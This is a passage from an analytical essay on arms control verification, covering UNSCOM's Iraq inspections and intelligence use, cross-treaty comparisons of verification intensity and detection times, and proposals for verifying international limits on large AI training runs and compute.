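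UNSCOM withdrew its earlier favourable conclusions. Its report of January 1999, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), said that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. American analysts at the time took the henhouse documents as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and admitted to them only when caught. After the war the CIA decided that the documents had been a genuine attempt to come clean, and that Iraq had ended its major concealment operations in 1995.

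A made-up example shows how this lowered the value of later inspections. Suppose an analyst thinks Iraq is equally likely to have disarmed or to be hiding weapons. If a disarmed Iraq would pass an inspection 90 percent of the time and a cheating Iraq only 20 percent, a clean result lowers the chance of cheating from 50 to 18 percent. If, after the defection, the analyst thinks a cheating Iraq would pass 60 percent of the time, the same result lowers it only to 40 percent.

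Inspectors also kept finding reasons to doubt Iraq's account. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and that the gas would have decayed anyway. But UNSCOM tested a dozen other shells in 1998 and found that the mustard was still at least 94 percent pure. That July an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might still have had those bombs in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document away. Laboratories also found traces of a nerve agent on warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemicals.

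In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because only Iraq had the information that could establish whether it had disarmed. The panel of March 1999 accepted that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when inspectors try to prove the absence of easily hidden items, and said that governments had to decide how much uncertainty they could tolerate.

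### The palaces and the bodyguards

After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons, which led it to the Special Security Organization. Coe and Vaynman explain that this agency both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Inspectors needed to search its offices and question its staff to find out whether the concealment had stopped, but anyone planning to kill Saddam would have wanted the same access. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them, so a thorough search would have revealed how his guards protected him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved these kinds of sites.

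Saddam had good reason to worry about inspections. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, who had attempted coups and assassinations, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of meetings that American forces later captured, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Soviet leaders had accepted missile inspectors once they decided that the visits would only embarrass their generals, but Saddam had to worry about inspectors learning where he slept.

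Pauly points to another complaint in the recordings, that Iraq got nothing for complying. In August 1991 Saddam was already saying that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". He later told advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 1998 he worried that his own colleagues might think Iraq was still hiding weapons, and assured them that it had "nothing; not even one screw".

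### Spying through the inspectors

American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's closest security forces. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio scanners that picked up the forces' coded messages, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders approved this because Iraq used the messages to direct its concealment. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, said in an account hosted by Global Policy Forum that his team would discard anything about Saddam's personal safety, and that the United States took control of the operation in April 1998.

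UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about the other operation, which Gellman (1999) described in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*. In March 1996 UNSCOM began transmitting pictures by radio from cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to its Baghdad office. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. American officials considered the risk of discrediting international inspection but thought discovery was unlikely. They also did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to the signals.

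Much of this account relies on anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the antenna story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. His successor, Richard Butler, privately said that if the story was true, both men had been "played for suckers".

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, immediately after the inspectors left. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that one of the main targets on the first evening was Saddam's sleeping quarters. The Arms Control Association cites reports that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped to choose the targets. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but denied that it was part of an effort to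 overthrow Saddam. That denial would have done little to reassure him.

### What inspectors had found by March 2003

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, but Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. This time the inspectors could enter the palaces. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview.

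The inspectors found no stocks of banned weapons and no active programme to make them, but they found some empty chemical warheads, and missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres farther than the rules allowed. Iraq began destroying one type of these missiles in early March 2003. It still could not account for many of its older weapons, and its declaration of December 2002 mostly repeated old information. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the key remaining tasks would take months. The United States invaded on 20 March.

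By then, Iraqi efforts to comply could look like cheating. In February, Secretary of State Colin Powell played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove references to "nerve agents". Powell took this as evidence of concealment. A later Pentagon study, described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that he had misread an attempt to clear away the remnants of the old programmes.

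After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the accompanying chapters, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The group thought Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. The inspectors had therefore largely disarmed Iraq, but any deal would have required them to keep monitoring it.

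### Was proof impossible?

Some scholars argue that inspections were bound to fail because nobody could prove that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, watching every possible site, could have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group did satisfy it at modest cost.

The Survey Group did not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons either. Iraq had declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and the group could confirm the destruction of only about 132. It could not search all of Iraq's conventional ammunition for chemical shells. Its leader accepted a small possibility that weapons remained, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war. American troops later found nearly 5,000 old chemical munitions, so strictly speaking Iraq had not been free of them. The American government still accepted that Iraq had had no significant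 arsenal. It could tolerate a few unexplained bombs after the war, so it did not need proof of complete absence.

Still, the Survey Group is a poor model for inspection by consent. It operated in an occupied country, and the prisoners it questioned no longer served a government that could punish them for talking. Many people also believed its findings because they embarrassed the government that had sent it.

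Iraq had a reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections beyond the threat to Saddam's security, although Coe and Vaynman say it had none. Pauly shows that Iraqi leaders hid their past programmes because they feared punishment for admitting to them. Iraq's new admissions after Kamil's defection confirmed that fear, since they increased suspicion and did not end the sanctions. Even if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam's security, inspectors would still have faced missing records and 550 missing shells.

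### Did Washington want a deal?

If the American government wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, safer inspections would not have helped. There is strong evidence that it did in 2002 and 2003. President George W. Bush told senators in March 2002 that "we're taking him out". A year later he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. Iraq had opened the palaces by then, so its fear of exposing them cannot explain the final decision to invade.

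The evidence for the 1990s is more mixed. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Ekeus later said lifting the sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders. But France and Russia had wanted to ease sanctions in stages to reward partial compliance, and Pauly finds that Saddam's advisers were discussing how to end the sanctions until about 1998.

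Coe and Vaynman's explanation therefore works best for 1995 to 1998, when inspectors most needed access to the palaces and the security service. Even then, it depends partly on the American wish for a new regime. A map of Saddam's bedroom was dangerous because the United States was helping people who wanted to kill him. If the United States had given up on regime change, inspection would have been much safer for him and an end to sanctions more believable. Making inspection safer without that change in policy would have left Iraq with little to gain from letting inspectors in.

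### Keeping inspectors' information from governments

In principle, a neutral body can solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it relied on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. Many of these came from the United States, the government Saddam most feared. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments.

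UNMOVIC followed that approach, but it still needed outside help. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons want tips and satellite photographs from national intelligence agencies, and those agencies usually want something back. Letting the host country examine the equipment is not enough either, if Iraqi technicians really did miss the antennas. The inspecting body would have to run its own equipment, analyse its own recordings and refuse to share raw information with any government, including those that fund it. The United States would have been the hardest to keep out, because it supplied much of the technology and had already decided that the intelligence was worth the risk to inspections.

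## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have used verification methods ranging from attachés and newspapers to inspectors stationed outside a missile factory for 13 years. The table compares the main cases. The "time to detection" column gives roughly how long a known violation took to come to light or, where no violation is known, the detection time officials aimed for or expected.

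| Case | Violation to catch | Means | Time to detection | Known gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | An extra battleship or a large excess in tonnage | Attachés, spies, press | Before an extra ship was finished, though excess weight could go unnoticed | Weight of individual ships | Japan left openly |
| Underground test ban, 1958–63 | A test above about 5 kilotons, later above magnitude 4.75 | Seismic stations and a few inspections a year | Tremor recorded at once, cause perhaps never known | Small or muffled tests | No agreement on underground tests |
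| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extra silos, missile submarines or missile defences | Satellites | About 4 years (Krasnoyarsk radar) | Warheads | Soviet Union dismantled the radar; United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any biological weapon | National intelligence only | About 4 years to strong evidence, 17 to an admission | Nearly everything | Large secret Soviet programme |
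| INF Treaty, 1987 | Any banned missile | Site inspections, resident monitors, satellites | About 3 years (9M729 missile) | Undeclared sites; no inspections after 2001 | About 2,700 missiles destroyed; United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I and New START, 1991–2026 | Warheads or missiles over the limits | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | No large violation known | Spare warheads, stored mobile missiles | Inspections stopped in 2020; New START expired in 2026 |
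| Nuclear safeguards | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Inspectors, cameras, seals | Goal of 1 month to 1 year | Secret plants | Iraq hid a programme before 1991; stronger rules followed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A militarily useful stockpile | Declarations, routine inspections, right to challenge inspections | No numerical goal | Small amounts, hidden stocks | About 72,000 declared tonnes destroyed; Syria kept using gas |
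| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Any banned weapon | Inspectors with very wide access | About 4 years (biological programme) | Weapons destroyed without records | Iraq largely disarmed; United States invaded |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Production of enough uranium for one bomb | Frequent inspections, 24-day limit for access to suspect sites | Probably weeks, with most of a year left to respond | Weapons work without uranium | United States left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits |

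Agreements with more verification did not reliably last longer. The ABM Treaty had no inspectors and lasted about 30 years, and the INF Treaty lasted 31. The Iran agreement had some of the strictest inspections, and the United States left it within three years.

The detection times are also similar. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the 9M729 missile, Iraq's biological weapons and the Soviet biological programme each took three or four years to come to light, even though inspectors were present only in Iraq. The decisive evidence came from satellites and other intelligence, a defector and an accident, not from a routine inspection. But these cases provide little evidence about what inspectors deter, and they exclude undetected violations.

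### The military value of cheating

One explanation for these differences is that governments demand more verification when cheating would bring a larger military advantage. American officials reasoned this way in the 1970s, when they accepted minimal checks on biological weapons but wanted more for chemical ones. SALT I fits this explanation badly, because it limited missiles that could destroy either country but had no inspectors. New START also fits badly. It allowed far fewer warheads than START I, so each hidden warhead would have mattered more, yet it had fewer inspections and no resident monitors.

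Wan, Miars and colleagues tested the idea on 31 agreements in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), the product of a two-day research event. They used a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Each agreement received a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of its verification, based on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
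- how much access inspectors have
- whether inspections are automatic, or a party can delay or reject them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement has provisions on national technical means

The team gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2 each. It gave automatic inspections and phase coverage only 1.5 each, because it saw them as part of the institutional framework and not as direct checks on weapons.

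Treaties on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones. START I had the highest score at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the Iran agreement at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which keep weapons out of particular places, also scored low. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47. This was above the high-risk average, so the low-risk average was below 22.5.

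The gap supports the idea that danger matters, but the outliers suggest it explains only part of the difference. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict verification from each other. This doesn't explain the Iran agreement, which ranked fourth although only Iran had to accept limits and inspections.

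The scores also depend on weights the team chose. Suppose treaty A scores 80 for the number of mechanisms and 30 for access, while treaty B scores 20 and 80. With equal weights, A leads 55 to 50. If access counts twice as much, B leads 60 to 47. The online tool, described by Miars, Riley and colleagues, lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change. This is a sensible way to handle the problem, but it also implies that no single ranking is correct.

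The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from the main parties enter any station in Antarctica at any time, a broader right than any American or Soviet negotiator accepted at home. It still scores low, partly because one simple right counts as few mechanisms. A score based on treaty provisions also gives little credit for the satellites that made SALT I acceptable. Such a score measures how much verification a treaty contains, whereas a threshold is how much assurance a government needed from all sources together.

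The number of parties may predict the type of inspection better than the danger of the weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from the same database. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47 percent of cases. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means were in two-party treaties. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found that the number of parties was the strongest predictor of inspection type. Much of this is practical, since exchanging inspectors is far easier for two governments than for a hundred.

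### The trade-off and the 40 percent

The transparency–security trade-off explains why governments sometimes refuse inspection even when they are complying, which military value cannot explain. Officials recognised the problem early. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA weighed more thorough inspection, which would reduce Soviet concealment, against a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviet Union acknowledged a similar problem in a 1959 disarmament proposal.

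The trade-off also helps explain which sites inspectors may visit under a deal. The Iran agreement gave them regular access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman point out that visits to those bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. On this view, critics who wanted complete transparency were asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

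Coe and Vaynman report that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. This figure measures total spending in those rivalries, not the share that the trade-off prevented states from cutting. The rivalries include the naval treaties, SALT I and the INF Treaty, which all succeeded, and spending that nobody proposed to limit. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off is probably responsible for "a substantial portion" of failures, and three settings chosen for their variety cannot show how large that portion is.

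A harder problem is that the severity of the trade-off depends partly on what leaders believe. Soviet leaders refused inspectors in 1983 and accepted them in 1987, although their factories held much the same secrets. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021), Soviet leaders in the early Cold War also feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. Explaining a government's refusal of inspection by a severe trade-off is circular if the refusal is the only evidence that the trade-off was severe. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by citing private discussions from before the decision. Their evidence is therefore better for Britain in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1990s than for the Soviet Union, where they rely more on memoirs.

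Inspection can also make the inspected state safer. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. But according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), the officials also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Saddam Hussein could not expect this benefit while the United States wanted to remove him anyway.

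### Civilian uses of military technology

Vaynman and Volpe look for the source of the trade-off in the technology itself. Nearly every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian applications, so they ask how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily monitors can tell a technology's military versions from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. When the versions look alike, monitors need more access. Vaynman and Volpe call the extent of a technology's use its "integration" and judge it by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply states can adopt more of it. Inspection is more dangerous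 for the inspected state when a technology is everywhere, because an inspector who comes to check one use is likely to see many unrelated secrets.

To test the theory, they examined 24 weapon technologies from the industrial era. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with several kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with national intelligence or restricted inspections |
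| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases, including nuclear material and chemical weapons. Some agreements with intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Their theory predicts that governments there need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to allow.

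The theory offers another reason why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded in 1972. American intelligence reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the missile programme. By 1971, space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads, while missiles sat in underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation would have made missiles easier to limit even without better satellites. It probably worked together with the better satellites, the larger Soviet arsenal and the decision to count silos. Nobody can separate the effects of these four changes, because they all happened within about eight years.

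Anti-satellite weapons provide a cleaner comparison. The superpowers tried three times to limit them, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that verification would require inspections that might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. The last attempt failed in the same years that the two governments signed and carried out the INF Treaty, so bad relations cannot be the whole reason. The technology is a plausible reason, though Reagan also wanted to build missile defences in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have restricted.

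The theory explains biological weapons less well. Modern biotechnology is in the dead zone, yet more than a hundred governments signed a ban on using it for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the ban's verification is so weak. But if both the absence of an agreement and a weak agreement support the prediction, very little could contradict it. The two dimensions also explain little about nuclear tests, which monitors mainly confused with earthquakes, not with civilian activity. And they cannot explain why Iraq refused inspections that other countries accepted for the same nuclear and chemical technologies.

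### Political change and the form of a deal

Technology changes slowly, while governments' demands can change within a year or two. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that states are more likely to make arms control agreements when political change in a rival country makes them less sure what that rival will do. The change can be a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. Other states only need to doubt their earlier judgement of the rival, even if they don't think it has become friendly.

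The kind of agreement two states sign depends on what they previously expected of each other. If they expected cooperation, they may have relied on an informal understanding. New doubts lead them to hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of information. If they expected cheating, they had no agreement. When they become less sure that the other side would cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

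The same kind of uncertainty can have opposite effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose restraint is worth 16 points to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 points under an informal understanding, 12 with light monitoring and 2 with intrusive monitoring. Light monitoring itself subtracts 1 point, and intrusive monitoring subtracts 5, mainly because it exposes secrets. No deal is worth zero. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

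| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −5.6 | −1.8 | 0.2 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −16.4 | −10.2 | −5.2 | No deal |

A state that trusted its rival but becomes less sure moves from the 10 percent row to the 30 percent row and adds light monitoring, while a state that expected cheating but becomes less sure moves from the 90 percent row to the 60 percent row and accepts an intrusive deal.

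Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in Congress. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Vaynman's example of the hedging path is the Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in 1999 after a modest thaw and changes of leader in both countries. Her example of the riskier path after a war is the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and an Israeli election that brought a new government to power.

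Her book also identifies about 225 agreements since 1713. In the 2014 dissertation it builds on, she ran statistical tests on data from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and unrest both made agreements more likely, after controlling for other causes. The effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship, as she predicted.

The INF Treaty could also be explained more simply than Vaynman explains it. Vaynman attributes the treaty to uncertainty, while the usual explanation is Gorbachev's evident interest in reform. Both explanations fit an American official who went from 90 percent sure that the Soviet Union would cheat to 60 percent sure, since that official would have become less certain and also formed a better opinion of Soviet leaders. The two explanations differ most when a rival's new leader seems more hostile than the last, which was not the case with Gorbachev.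 SALT I is ambiguous too. It came during a period of better relations and had little intrusive monitoring, as the hedging path would predict, but the use of satellites explains the limited monitoring just as well.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues explain timing differently in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026). They sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by their oversight and found that nearly 40 percent had none. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s, and none in the 2000s. They think such agreements require mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman reject the need for trust, pointing out that states often negotiate without expecting the other side to comply. In the INF Treaty, the United States insisted on resident inspectors because it did not trust the Soviet Union, which supports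 Egel and Vaynman's view.

Preferences in Washington may also explain much of the drop in the 2000s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), the administration of George W. Bush usually preferred unilateral or improvised measures to formal treaties. A change of government can therefore prevent or end agreements as well as make them possible. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran agreement is the clearest example. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), in another analysis of the Uppsala data, concludes that an agreement is limited most by whether anyone at home will make sacrifices to keep it. Vaynman's theory explains why uncertainty leads governments to sign at unlikely moments, but a later government may be convinced that the deal was a mistake.

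### Failed talks and the missing record

Databases of arms control agreements mostly contain agreements that governments signed, so they can hide the obstacles that researchers want to measure. Suppose governments discuss 40 agreements that would need intrusive inspection, and in half of them the inspectors would learn dangerous secrets. If governments reject those 20 and sign the rest, all the signed treaties will have inspections that expose little. A researcher who studied only the treaties might conclude that inspection is fairly safe, even though fear of it stopped half the deals.

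The same bias affects the finding that nearly 40 percent of agreements had no oversight. Governments may have needed no inspectors because violations were easy to see, as with battleships, or because they had little interest in cheating. The figure also excludes talks that failed because one side insisted on inspectors. The categories are not entirely reliable either, since Wan, Tefera and colleagues include SALT in their account of independent inspection, although SALT I had no inspectors.

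It is similarly unclear whether outside monitors help agreements survive. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War and links failure to great-power rivalry where the parties did not delegate tasks to others. In related work at Leiden University, Lippert found that success was only weakly correlated with delegation as a whole, but strongly related to the presence of third-party states or international organisations. Third parties may help agreements survive, or governments that already want an agreement to survive may be more willing to let third parties in, and a sample of 22 signed agreements is not enough to tell which.

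Researchers have tried several ways to bring failures back into the data:

- Kreps compiled a dataset for *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* that covers agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect.
- Vaynman compares pairs of states and includes outcomes in which they signed nothing.
- Vaynman and Volpe start from a list of weapon technologies, whether or not anyone limited them.

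Each method still requires a decision about what counts as a failure. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and general technologies such as semiconductors and combustion engines. Most of these would fall into the dead zone and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look more successful. But states had little reason to want such limits, so the lack of agreements would not be evidence about verification. A proposal that officials dropped in private because they expected a refusal may never appear in any dataset.

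Agreements imposed after wars can mislead about what inspections a government would freely accept. Germany gave Allied inspectors wide access under the Treaty of Versailles because it had lost the war. The case still shows how inspectors worked with that access. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many able to produce both military and civilian goods, and according to Vaynman and Volpe, the inspectors often could not tell general machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Iraq's acceptance of inspectors in 1991 is also weak evidence of what a government would freely accept.

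### Three reasons for refusing a deal

When a government rejects an agreement as unverifiable, its reason may be that it could not detect cheating, that inspectors would learn too much, or that it does not want the agreement. Governments often give the same public explanation in all three cases, but the evidence for each reason differs.

If weak detection is the obstacle, better sensors or a different limit should make a deal possible. SALT I fits this pattern. Interwar limits on aircraft probably do too, at least for the United States, but Britain was more afraid of what inspectors would see.

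A government's fear that inspections will be exploited is evident from what it protects. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites connected with Saddam's personal security. The United States worried about its stealth technology but accepted Soviet inspectors at a rocket-motor plant. Changing the inspections can help in such cases, as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk did. Better satellites would not have helped there because the missile was inside a canister.

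If a government does not want an agreement, meeting its demand for verification will not produce one. Underground testing continued for decades after monitoring had become good enough to verify a ban, and Nixon probably expected Moscow to refuse the inspections he wanted for multiple-warhead missiles. A government can also have mixed motives. American officials proposed "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections partly for show, but they came to genuinely fear espionage once it seemed that Moscow might accept.

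The biological weapons protocol combined all three. Hidden laboratories were hard to find, and the United States had defensive research to protect. But it also skipped the trial inspections that might have shown whether it could solve either problem, and it ruled out any changes to the text, which left its allies nothing to negotiate.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that researchers should ask whether adversaries want to negotiate at all before discussing verification. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further and says that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to overturn the existing order. But the Soviet Union also wanted to displace American power, and it still signed SALT I and the INF Treaty. Rivals with opposed aims can share an interest in avoiding a particular outcome. Egel and Vaynman accept that shared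 interest is necessary but argue that it is not enough, because states must still find a level of transparency that both can tolerate.

One practical check is whether a government will name an amount of verification it would accept. The United States did so in 1963, when it asked for seven inspections a year, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain over. Even this check can mislead, because a complete test ban probably lacked the votes in the Senate whatever number Khrushchev accepted.

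## What states would need to see before trusting limits on AI compute

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments could at least bargain over a number of inspections. Governments that wanted to limit AI would need numbers too, which would depend on what the agreement restricts. Daley describes a simple agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run above a set size, and neither could carry out such a run unless a joint technical body monitored it. Training is the process that produces an AI model, and a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

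Both countries could keep building more capable models. Each would get only a warning of what the other was doing, which is less than a cap would provide but easier to accept. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that they could not alter without being detected. The joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access where the two did not match. Other countries that host many AI chips would also have to cooperate.

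### The four quantities for a training run

The size of the violation depends on how large a run the parties must declare. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used for AI, projected that by 2027 developers would have trained between about 10 and 80 notable models with more than 10²⁶ operations each. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The training runs of leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Suppose the two governments set the threshold at 10²⁷ operations, twice the size of Grok 4's run.

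Detection has to come early because the owner of a finished model can copy it to any number of places, whereas dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar ended that violation. Daley points out that a system that finds a secret run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Monitors therefore have only until the run ends, usually a few months, to find it.

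The response to a violation is harder to specify. Daley suggests closer inspection or a loss of market access. The other state could also start a matching training run, but only if it has enough chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it could catch up faster, and China would need more warning.

The required probability of detecting a violation is no clearer for AI than it was for nuclear testing. Governments would again have to decide whether they wanted to deter cheating or to be fairly sure of catching it.

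### What outsiders can see

Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The unit serves the same purpose as the IAEA's significant quantity. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

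Sites this large are hard to hide. At the same ratio of power to chips, even 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 160 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much as the small secret enrichment plant that Cochran described. But an operator could split the chips among many smaller buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, verification would have to cover small data centres too.

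The supply of chips is easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations brief (2025). Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of the American stock.

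Outsiders know much less about China's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because information is so limited. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found so much uncertainty that it recommends the US government collect more information from cloud companies.

Outside observation also does not show what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues report that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre cannot yet reliably identify the kind of work being done. The same building may train a new model, answer customers' questions and run military software. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, an AI data centre is easy to recognise, but its military use is hard to distinguish from its civilian use. Daley places it somewhere between a missile silo, which has a clear military purpose, and a fermenter, which also has civilian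 uses.

### What needs the other side's help

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Under one of their schemes, the two sides would install simple devices that both had checked to record what the chips in each data centre process. They would also build a shared data centre where software examines the records and reports only whether the operator followed the rules. An article in Lawfare explains that this approach lets one state be certain that the right program examined the right data without seeing the data itself. Recent AI chips have some of the necessary security features. A purely mathematical version, the zero-knowledge proof, would protect secrets better but takes far too much computing power to use at this scale.

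Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 percent of a country's AI hardware and ask how much the other 20 percent should worry its rival. They answer that this depends on why the states wanted the agreement, and they do not give a figure for how certain a state must be that its rival is complying. They add that negotiators could adjust the level of certainty quite finely by combining many different tools and using each more or less intensively.

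In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that monitors must check two things: that declared uses of chips follow the rules, and that nobody is making large undeclared uses of chips in known or hidden data centres. By large they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. The paper describes six "layers" of verification that could provide these checks.

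| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
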